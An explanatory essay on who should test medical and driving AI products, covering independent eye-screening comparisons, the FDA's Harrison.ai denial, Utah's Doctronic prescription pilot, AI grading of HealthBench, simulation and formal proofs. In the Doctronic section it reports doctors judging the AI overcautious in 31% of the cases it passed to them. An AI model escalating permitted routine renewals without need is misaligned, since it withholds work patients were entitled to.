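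People also have to decide which harms count, and how much. Sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes an appointment, while telling someone with failing lungs to wait a day can kill them. A tester who counts each as one error may prefer a different product from a tester who gives missed emergencies more weight. The people affected should have a say in this. Kalkar and colleagues describe a proposal to test the accessibility of AI tools by having people with disabilities join the test teams and try the tools in homes and workplaces.

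The remaining reason is that human testers can be held accountable. If one passes a dangerous product, a court can question them and an authority can revoke their licence. An Ohio bill that Kalkar and colleagues describe would allow the state to revoke the licence of a verification body that lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An AI model has no licence or livelihood to lose, although the company that runs it does.

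These reasons show that people should set the answers, choose the priorities and sign the result, but not that they must carry out every step. People also make mistakes. In diabetic eye screening, human graders miss 2–4% of the cases that need referral, according to Rudnicka and colleagues.

### A protocol for testing products side by side

Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, set out how outsiders should compare these products. Their example is software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They wanted to avoid a problem with a 2021 American study of seven such systems. Some of the systems were much worse than others, but buyers could not tell which because the researchers left out the names at the vendors' request.

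The protocol has six steps, and each guards against a particular bias:

1. Define the use. The testers state who will use the product, on which patients and where, and check this against each product's approved purpose. Nobody can then choose a flattering task afterwards, and no product fails at a job it was never meant to do.
2. Invite every eligible product. The testers search systematically for approved products and publish the list of companies they invited, with the replies. This prevents selection bias, such as comparing a favourite only with weak rivals.
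3. Use unseen and representative data. A system may score well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones, so the developers must not have used the test images. The set also needs enough severe cases and enough patients from each important group, or a good average could hide dangerous misses.
4. Fix the pass mark in advance. The testers register the minimum sensitivity and specificity before they see any results, as researchers do with the outcomes of a clinical trial. They then cannot move the bar to suit a product.
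5. Require vendors to accept publication under their names. They must agree before the test, so a company cannot see a poor score and then ask for anonymity. This guards against publication bias, in which bad results disappear.
6. Repeat the test for new versions and new products. An old score may not describe the current software, and a single comparison would favour companies that happened to be on the market at the time.

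Cleland and colleagues acknowledge that requiring companies to be named creates its own bias, because a company that expects to do badly can decline to take part. The published list of invitations shows which companies declined, but not how their systems would have performed.

Rudnicka and colleagues, some of whom also helped to write the protocol, ran a study of this kind in a London screening programme. They used about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits. They needed that many to measure how well the systems detected the most serious stage of the disease with about the same precision for White, Black and South Asian patients. No vendor had trained on the images or could see the human grades. The researchers based their pass mark on the programme's standard for its own graders, which is above 85% sensitivity and above 80% specificity.

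Researchers comparing AI systems invited 25 companies twice and gave them 15 months to submit their software, but eight took part. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a later comparison in Tanzania that began with 26 systems and tested four. Some of the others did not meet the study's criteria, but some developers declined or never replied.

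### From useful to mandatory

Cleland and colleagues call these studies "a necessary step" towards safe use. They want journals to insist on product names and health services to look for such studies when they buy, but they do not ask for a law requiring the studies. These measures may be enough for a national screening programme, which can decline to buy from any company that refuses the test.

If buyers value independent tests, companies with good products have a reason to volunteer, and buyers can treat a refusal as a warning. The case for a legal requirement therefore needs a reason why voluntary testing would fail. The clearest reason is that the buyer is often not the person at risk. A haulage firm buys a driverless truck to save money, but people in nearby cars bear part of the danger.

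Test results are also expensive to produce and free to copy. A hospital that pays for a trial helps every other hospital, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an AI audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", although another group told the agency that this was small compared with the cost of development. According to an expert report quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare*, the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured because evaluations are "extremely challenging or not required". A mandate would supply the missing requirement but would not make the evaluations easier.

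A buyer also learns little from one company's refusal to be tested when 17 of 25 companies refuse. Even willing testers may not get access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. This is a good argument for a right of access, which is a smaller demand than compulsory testing.

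Disclosure could solve part of the problem without keeping products off the market. NHTSA crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, but a car with a poor rating can stay on sale. Brooks credits the programme's success to NHTSA's independent testing and opposes a proposal to let manufacturers submit their own results instead. A public rating for eye-screening software looks feasible, since the London researchers have come close to producing one. Forcing companies to publish their existing figures would do less, because those figures would still come from different patients. Even a good rating mostly helps the people who choose a product, so it would do less to protect pedestrians.

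Insurance could protect patients and road users better. If a company must pay for the injuries it causes, its insurer has a reason to ask for outside tests, or to charge more without them. But this depends on injured people being able to win compensation. Brooks warned that the SELF DRIVE Act could threaten state liability claims, and that arbitration clauses could push customers' disputes into private hearings. In medicine, the cause of an injury is often hard to prove. When a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert and a patient dies, the family may never learn about the tool, and the patient might have died anyway. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price a new kind of product.

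Kalkar and colleagues report that some American states have begun to choose between these routes for AI in general. Connecticut is piloting voluntary checks by approved outside bodies, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks.

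The market failures best justify mandatory testing where the harm would be severe, the person at risk had no say in choosing the product, and neither a powerful buyer nor a court is likely to step in. They do not justify it for every medical and driving product. Kalkar and colleagues would also consider whether the harm can be reversed and how much the system does without a human, and they judge each use separately. Under their approach, a hospital could use a model to draft appointment letters without an outside test, but the model might need one before it could decide which patients are seen first.

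## The case for developer testing backed by surveillance

Supporters of developer testing backed by surveillance argue that developers can test better than outsiders, that some faults appear only in use, and that careless companies face consequences for their mistakes. They can hold this view without believing that companies are always honest. They also argue that waiting for more tests can itself cause deaths.

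A developer knows what data it trained its system on, where the system performed poorly in earlier trials and which shortcuts the engineers took. It can aim its tests at those weak points, while an outsider who can only enter cases and see the outputs has to guess where they are. But the developer may prefer not to publish the weaknesses it finds.

Software also changes faster than outsiders can retest it. A company might release several versions in the 15 months vendors were given to enter the London eye-screening study. Some opponents of looser rules accept part of this argument. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026), for example, told the FDA that many AI models have to stay "locked" after clearance. Hospitals' patients and scanners keep changing, so banning controlled updates may make a product more dangerous.

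Any test before sale can miss rare harms, whoever runs it. Suppose a fault injures one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). As a rule of thumb, a trial of n patients in which nobody is harmed rules out only harm rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3 in 1,000 for this trial. Once a million patients have used the product, the fault will have injured about 100 of them, and a regulator who collects reports has a chance of seeing the pattern.

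Crash reporting shows how this can work. Since 2021, companies have had to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver-assistance systems that still need an attentive human. Before that, the agency often learned of such crashes from the news. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had prompted seven recalls and helped open seven formal investigations. The reports help investigators decide where to look, but the crash counts do not measure how safe the cars are because they do not include miles driven.

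Surveillance is harder in medicine than in driving, because a crash is obvious but a patient whose tumour was missed by software thinks the scan was clear. RSNA warns that such failures "may be silent". The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) adds that reporting of harm is voluntary, so often nobody can know whether a device has a history of problems. The center cites older software for reading mammograms, which clinics had adopted widely before studies found that it led to more false positives and more women being called back, with no clear reduction in deaths. Routine fault reports would probably not have revealed this, because a single false alarm looks like ordinary caution.

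The threat of recalls and lawsuits is meant to keep developers careful. One recall can affect a company's whole fleet. Lawsuits are a weaker threat when victims cannot trace the cause of their injury, as with a missed sepsis alert, or when a start-up has too little money to pay for the harm it could do.

### What delay costs

If an automated car is safer than the driver it would replace, keeping it off the road for another year of testing means more people die in crashes caused by human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American institute RAND, tried to quantify this with a model summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They compared a rule that allows automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

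In simplified form, the number of lives saved in a year is

lives saved = D × a × s

where D is the number of road deaths if people did all the driving, a is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and s is how much safer they are per mile. Kalra and Groves also let the total amount of driving change and allowed for improvements in ordinary cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With D at 37,000, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles would save 185 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save about 26,600.

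RAND's article sets out two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, early release saves about 520,000 more lives. Cars that are only 10% safer directly save few of these, because there would be few such cars at first. The main benefit is that more automated cars are already on the road by the time they become very safe. The model assumes that buyers take decades to switch and that the cars improve as they drive more miles, so an early start brings forward both adoption and improvement.

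In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, early release of autonomous vehicles saved more lives in the long run, and in most it also saved more in the near term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the gain could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the safety gain as known, when a regulator has only an estimate. If a car entered as 10% safer is in fact 10% more dangerous, s is negative, and the 185 lives saved each year become 185 extra deaths. The losses would grow as more people bought the car. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had become safer than a human driver. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so confirming a 10% difference from deaths alone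 would take billions of miles.

The study also compares safety standards for release without comparing who does the testing. A law could require an outside laboratory to apply the 10% standard and still allow early release. The effect on lives would depend on how long the outside test delayed that release. The 520,000 lives, divided evenly over the 20 years of delay, come to 26,000 a year, so even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths if it held back everything that followed. But an outside test might add little delay if it ran alongside the company's own trials with safety drivers. The RAND figures are therefore a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one against independent testing.

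Kalra did not recommend releasing the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people, because she thought a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. She thought the right threshold was probably between the two extremes. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which was developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

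Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, so the totals are more useful for comparing rules than for forecasting. The safety gain is less hypothetical now that Waymo, by its own analysis, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. However, Waymo's record is poor evidence about a rival's first car, or even about a very different system built by Waymo.

### The Harrison.ai petition

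In 2026, the FDA had to decide how much a company's record with one product should count when it launches another. Harrison.ai had petitioned the agency on October 22, 2025, to let companies with a cleared radiology product launch similar ones without premarket review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The exemption described in a public notice by the FDA (2025) would cover software that helps diagnose suspected cancers, analyses medical images, moves urgent scans up the queue (triage), or both detects and diagnoses disease. For triage software, a company would need at least one earlier clearance for a triage product. For the other three types, an earlier clearance for any one of them would be enough. The company would also have to monitor its products after sale, train users and tell them more about how the software worked.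 It would still have to meet existing quality-system rules and the special controls for each type of device.

By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days, or by about April 20, 2026.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website, Harrison.ai cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. A chest X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time for a radiologist. The company described software that could check it for more than 100 findings, while its nine American clearances cover only 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain scans. This is the argument from delay again, and it has the same gap as the RAND model. Earlier access helps only if patients do better with the software, and wide use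 abroad does not establish that they do.

Harrison.ai counted 48 public comments and wrote that they broadly agreed on the need for action. Carey writes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the comments opposed the petition. The consultancy Innolitics (2026) looked at only 20 submissions and found a more even split, with six for, six against and eight offering conditional support.

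The American College of Radiology was among the groups that asked for changes if the proposal went ahead. Its chief executive, Dana Smetherman, warned of "strategically flexible interpretations" of the exemption, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. She said members were especially worried about companies with little experience of FDA rules.

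RSNA opposed the exemption outright. Software that works on mammograms may fail on lung scans, because the patients, the images and the likely errors differ. RSNA also thought that surveillance of medical AI was not developed enough to replace premarket review. Doctors would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence".

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. One of its usual conditions for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before anyone is hurt, or that the changes would not materially raise the risk. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists could detect such changes by looking at the images themselves. Carey reports that the FDA disagreed. If software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the software is right without a biopsy, so a doctor may learn of an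 error only after it has harmed the patient.

The FDA also doubted that one clearance showed a company could develop the next product well. It had looked at all the 510(k) submissions under one product code for this kind of software over several years, and found that its reviewers had put every one on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had an authorisation for similar software. The FDA added that each company would have designed its own monitoring plan to suit the risks it saw, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate those plans.

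Harrison.ai read the same statistic differently, arguing that if every submission fails at first, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. That is possible, since a hold is a request for more information and does not prove that a product is dangerous. But the statistic still weakens this petition, which treated earlier clearances as a sign that a company knew how to test. Review also was not stopping most products from reaching hospitals. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2025.

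As an alternative, the FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans for their updates, and encouraged them to discuss these plans with the agency through its Q-Submission programme before applying. RSNA wanted to make the plans compulsory and have both hospitals and vendors report problems directly to the FDA.

In a post, Harrison.ai welcomed change plans but objected that they leave the standard of evidence unchanged. The FDA often expects a study in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. Harrison.ai supports a commenter's proposal to rely mainly on cheaper tests of the software alone, and wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries. Tests of the software alone are a poor substitute if radiologists trust it too much or ignore it, because the patient's diagnosis depends on what the radiologist does with the result. Accepting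 foreign data seems more reasonable, provided the patients and scanners are similar.

Companies already run most of these tests, so the petition would have removed independent review rather than independent testing. The National Center for Health Research asked that any exemption require external validation at several hospitals, but did not ask that outsiders run it. The denial therefore left developers running the tests and the FDA reviewing them.

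### Staged release

Regulators can allow limited use of a product, look at the results and then decide whether to allow more, so they do not have to choose between holding it back and letting everyone use it.

NHTSA has adopted this approach for automated vehicles that need a general exemption from its safety standards. In the past it attached few conditions to exemptions, and any conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. That suits a car that never changes, but an automated car might begin at low speed in one neighbourhood and, after several updates, drive across a whole city. Conditions strict enough for the first stage would be pointless later, and the agency could not sensibly write the later ones in advance.

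NHTSA now issues an operational authorisation with each such exemption when it thinks continuing oversight is needed. The authorisation sets out what the company can do with the vehicles at first, and the company can begin commercial use immediately within those limits. It can later ask for wider permission. If a safety problem appears, NHTSA can change the terms without restarting the exemption process. But in its July 2026 notice, the agency gave no crash rate or mileage that would earn a company wider permission. The scheme also doesn't cover automated cars that meet every existing standard, since they need no exemption.

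Permission could also expire. An ordinary 510(k) clearance has no end date, so the FDA has to act to remove a disappointing product from the market. Under a time-limited clearance, the company would have to supply confirming data by a deadline or stop selling. European regulators similarly grant some urgently needed medicines conditional authorisations that last a year and can be renewed. The deadline gives the company a strong reason to finish its follow-up study, but it may be hard to enforce once hospitals have built their routines around the product. The company would also usually run the study, unless the regulator required someone else to do it.

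### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying staged release combined with expiring permission. A pilot that went live in January 2026 lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. State and federal law do not ordinarily allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

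A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs. It can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

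The signed terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduce the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

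Fortune (2026) reported a different first phase, in which doctors check 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The permission lasts 12 months, and Doctronic can ask for one extension of up to 12 more months. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

Doctronic must show consistent safety before it can leave the first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score, so officials can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

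In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every prescription. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the board mainly objected to what would happen later.

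Results for the first five months appeared in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor supported renewal for 97% of the recommendations. Because the second doctor reviewed only the first doctor's objections, this figure could not have been lower than 91%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged it overcautious in 31% of them.

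At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations. Reviewing a 5–10% sample, as in the third phase, would catch only about three to six of them. Most of the objections may not matter much. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, describe the risks as generally mild and report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

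About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit. The early phases can catch a bad system, but they are too small to establish that a good one is safe enough for everyone. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase came through unharmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 80. After a clean second phase, it could still be about 1 in 400, or 25 in every 10,000 patients. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people might use the system in its first year.

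The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so officials had not advanced it automatically. By then the state had started an independent review of Doctronic's data and listed changes to the pilot, including removing one drug and clarifying who was liable for errors. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, had criticised the contract as murky on liability, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned that a company might make large changes to a system after winning approval for a modest one.

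In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One will let an AI system examine patients with mild to moderate acne and prescribe treatment for a year (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*). The state is bringing in outside evaluators for the new pilots, whereas Doctronic's own doctors produced the first results in the prescription pilot (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

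## The case for automated checking

Supporters of automated checking point first to the time human grading takes. Zheng, Li and colleagues report in *ClinConsensus* (2026) that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice from AI models, contains 48,562 criteria and that 262 physicians helped build it. At half a minute per criterion, a doctor would need about 400 hours to grade one model's answers, and would have to start again after the next update. Software can repeat the whole test for every version.

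Supporters also expect software to be more consistent. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* that results from a small panel of doctors can be hard to reproduce with a different panel. A program can apply the same criteria to every product, although an AI grader's verdicts can change when it grades the same answers again. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had a model grade the same answers twice against the same criteria, and 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

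Whether an automated test is independent depends on who runs it. For example, a test that a hospital runs on a product it may buy is independent, but the same test run by the seller is developer testing.

### Grading answers against doctors' criteria

HealthBench works in four steps:

1. Doctors write criteria for a particular conversation and give each one a number of points. If a user describes chest pain, telling them to call an ambulance might earn 9 points, and telling them to wait until morning might lose 8.
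2. The model under test answers the user.
3. A second model, the grader, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It does this for every criterion.
4. A program adds up the points and averages the scores over all the conversations.

The score for one conversation is

score = points for the criteria met / highest possible total

Suppose the criteria are worth +9, +5, +6 and −8. An answer that meets the first two but also contains the 8-point error scores (9 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 0.30. Doctors have decided what a good answer contains and how much each part matters, and the software marks the answers.

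OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with doctors who had judged the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader scored 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect and "met" and "not met" verdicts count equally. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the grader and the doctors and between one doctor and another.

Matching the doctors is a fairly low standard for a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts and found that the doctors were split on 22.5% of items, where an item is one answer checked against one criterion. Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% would be expected by chance. The doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so two doctors who ticked boxes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

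Newer graders seem to do better. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and tested nine grader set-ups on 997 verdicts that physicians had settled after review. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851, while two doctors working separately scored 0.756 against each other.

That comparison favors the software, because the software graders were measured against settled answers and the doctors against one another. The doctors agreed on 75.6% of the items they shared. If the reviewers kept those verdicts and sided with one doctor on each of the rest, the average doctor matched the settled answers on about 88% of items (75.6% plus half of 24.4%). This figure overstates the doctors' accuracy, since their own verdicts helped determine the answers. The best graders are probably about as good as one doctor at this task.

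Agreement between AI and human graders varies a lot from task to task. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), an AI grader agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 items, though all the answers came from one model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites less encouraging work, including a study in which AI graders' ratings differed substantially from those of more than 400 physicians.

Buckley and colleagues compared eight AI graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. No grader agreed with the physicians as closely as the physicians agreed with each other on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave the answers an average of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%. With a pass mark of 70%, the answers would pass if Gemini graded them and fail if GPT-5 or Claude did. A tester can't simply correct for a strict grader, because Claude marked more harshly than the physicians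 on one task and more generously on another.

A few examples marked by doctors can bring an automated checker into closer agreement with them. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with physicians at least as much as they agreed with each other. PrecepTron is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so the hospital could test a product without sending patient records to another company.

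Better grading does not help if the criteria are wrong. Hisada and colleagues found HealthBench criteria that took away 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and two that contradicted each other, one rewarding and the other penalising stopping the same medicine. Another conversation, about chest pain, came from Brazil, and its criterion for calling an ambulance required Brazilian phone numbers. When the team translated the conversation without adapting it, none of 54 AI answers earned those points. After they adapted it for Japan, 48 did. A doctor grading by hand might have noticed the mistake, but an automated grader will apply a bad criterion thousands of times.

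High scores can also reward guessing. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 40 or so words of difficult published cases. It included the right diagnosis among ten suggestions in 42% of them, but put it first in only 12%. Tech Policy Press describes a Microsoft study in which leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers had removed the images. People have to look at what a test rewards before they can trust the score. (A grader may also share the tested model's blind spots or favour its answers.)

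### Simulated driving

Simulators let engineers test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. They are also quicker than road testing, which engineers may have to repeat after a software update.

A typical simulated test runs like this:

1. Engineers choose a scenario, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. They can write it by hand, generate it with software or reconstruct it from a crash report.
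2. The simulator calculates what the car's cameras and other sensors would detect.
3. The driving software responds by steering, braking or accelerating.
4. The simulator moves the car and the child, which changes what the sensors detect next. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scenario ends.
5. A program checks the run against limits that engineers have set, such as a minimum distance from the child. It then changes the child's speed or the light and starts again.

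Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. They might connect the car's actual computer to simulated sensors, or drive a real car on an empty track while its software reacts to a virtual pedestrian. A company can therefore report a test "on a real vehicle" even though the traffic was simulated.

Engineers check a simulator by running the same driving software through the same scenario in simulation and on a real road or track, then comparing the results. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, describes a comparison of steering angle, distance from the intended path, sideways acceleration and how abruptly the acceleration changed. Researchers can check simulated traffic by comparing its crash rates, near misses and following distances with those on real roads.

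Close agreement on such measures is reassuring, but a regulator mainly needs to know whether a system that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways simulator results can mislead. A simulator that is harsher than reality produces false alarms, which waste engineers' time, while one that is more lenient creates false confidence by hiding failures that will happen on the road.

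False confidence is also harder to discover. Engineers investigate a failed run and may find that the simulator was at fault, but they have little reason to look again at a run that passed. They should therefore repeat a random sample of the passes on a track. Even if all 100 runs in a sample passed again, up to about 3% of the simulator's other passes could be failures in reality.

Research on the gap between simulated and real driving is patchy. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. Only 61 used more than one of four broad types of measure: what the sensors detect, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. A simulator could produce convincing camera images and still get the tyres' grip wrong. The review also cites evidence that different simulators can give different results for the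 same driver-assistance system.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at estimating how often a car will crash. If engineers can reproduce a fault on a track, it is real even if the simulator was crude. But the accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on whether the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones. A company with a large fleet on the road, such as Waymo, can check this more easily than a newcomer can.

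### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, which no number of test runs can do. Someone states a property in exact mathematical terms, a person or an AI model writes a proof that the code has that property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

The checker rejects any invalid proof, so it matters little who wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), a blog post in favour of the method, argues that it doesn't matter if AI models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will make them try again. This removes much of the usual objection to developers checking their own work, but the objection still applies to their choice of property, since they could choose to prove something easy and unimportant.

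Proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster approach, which the company announced in October 2026 with its partner Theorem. Its AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The project had four steps:

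1. The team took libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. People had already written small test programs for these libraries.
2. The team turned the tests into properties to prove. A test can show that a program did not crash on the inputs somebody tried. The new property was that it would exit normally on every input below a size limit.
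3. Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.
4. A proof checker verified them. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, far more than people could have reviewed by hand.

The guarantees are strong but narrow. They cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library could meet the no-crash property and still return a wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but the Anthropic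 project supports their point, since it relied on properties that people had already partly written as tests.

A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification gives users what they need. For a sepsis tool, a proof could show that the alarm always sounds when the score passes the threshold, or that a missing blood test never crashes the program. But no property of the code can settle whether a patient has sepsis, so somebody has to compare the tool's alarms with what happened to real patients.

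A manoeuvre is closer to mathematics, because physics gives the distance a car needs to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is how hard the car brakes. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop. Engineers could prove that under these conditions the car always stops in time for a stationary obstacle it detects 27 metres ahead. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 45 metres and hits the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the road is false. The proof also doesn't help if the camera never detects the obstacle.

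Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but does not feel much more confident in a system when told it is "formally verified". That seems the right attitude to a medical or driving product. A buyer should ask which property the company proved and under what assumptions.

### Does the tester have to be human?

People still do part of the work in each method:

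| Method | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| AI grading | Write and weight the criteria; mark sample answers to check the grader | Grades the answers and adds up the points |
| Simulated driving | Set the limits for a safe run; compare some runs with real driving | Varies, runs and scores the scenarios |
| Formal proof | Choose the property and the assumptions | Writes and checks the proof |

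Software is also starting to help write the criteria. Hisada and colleagues had an AI model draft the Japanese criteria. Specialist doctors accepted its draft for 81% of them and wrote only 4% from scratch. The model mostly added detail, while the doctors split up muddled criteria, removed bad ones and changed the point values.

Experts often disagree, which makes keeping them in these roles harder to defend. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormal cells. Their HealthBench analysis suggests that replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would change little, because differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so fuller cases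 might help, but missing information also explained only a small part of the disagreement.

Disagreement among doctors can decide whether a product passes. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues tested a symptom tool made by their employer, Verily. Software wrote the cases and played the patients. Panels of five doctors judged how urgently each patient needed care, without seeing the tool's advice, and the most common view became the reference standard. The doctors were unanimous in only 409 of 770 cases.

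| Cases the panel judged urgent | Number | Tool underrated the urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unanimous | 312 | 3 (1%) |
| Other cases | 94 | 25 (27%) |
| All | 406 | 28 (6.9%) |

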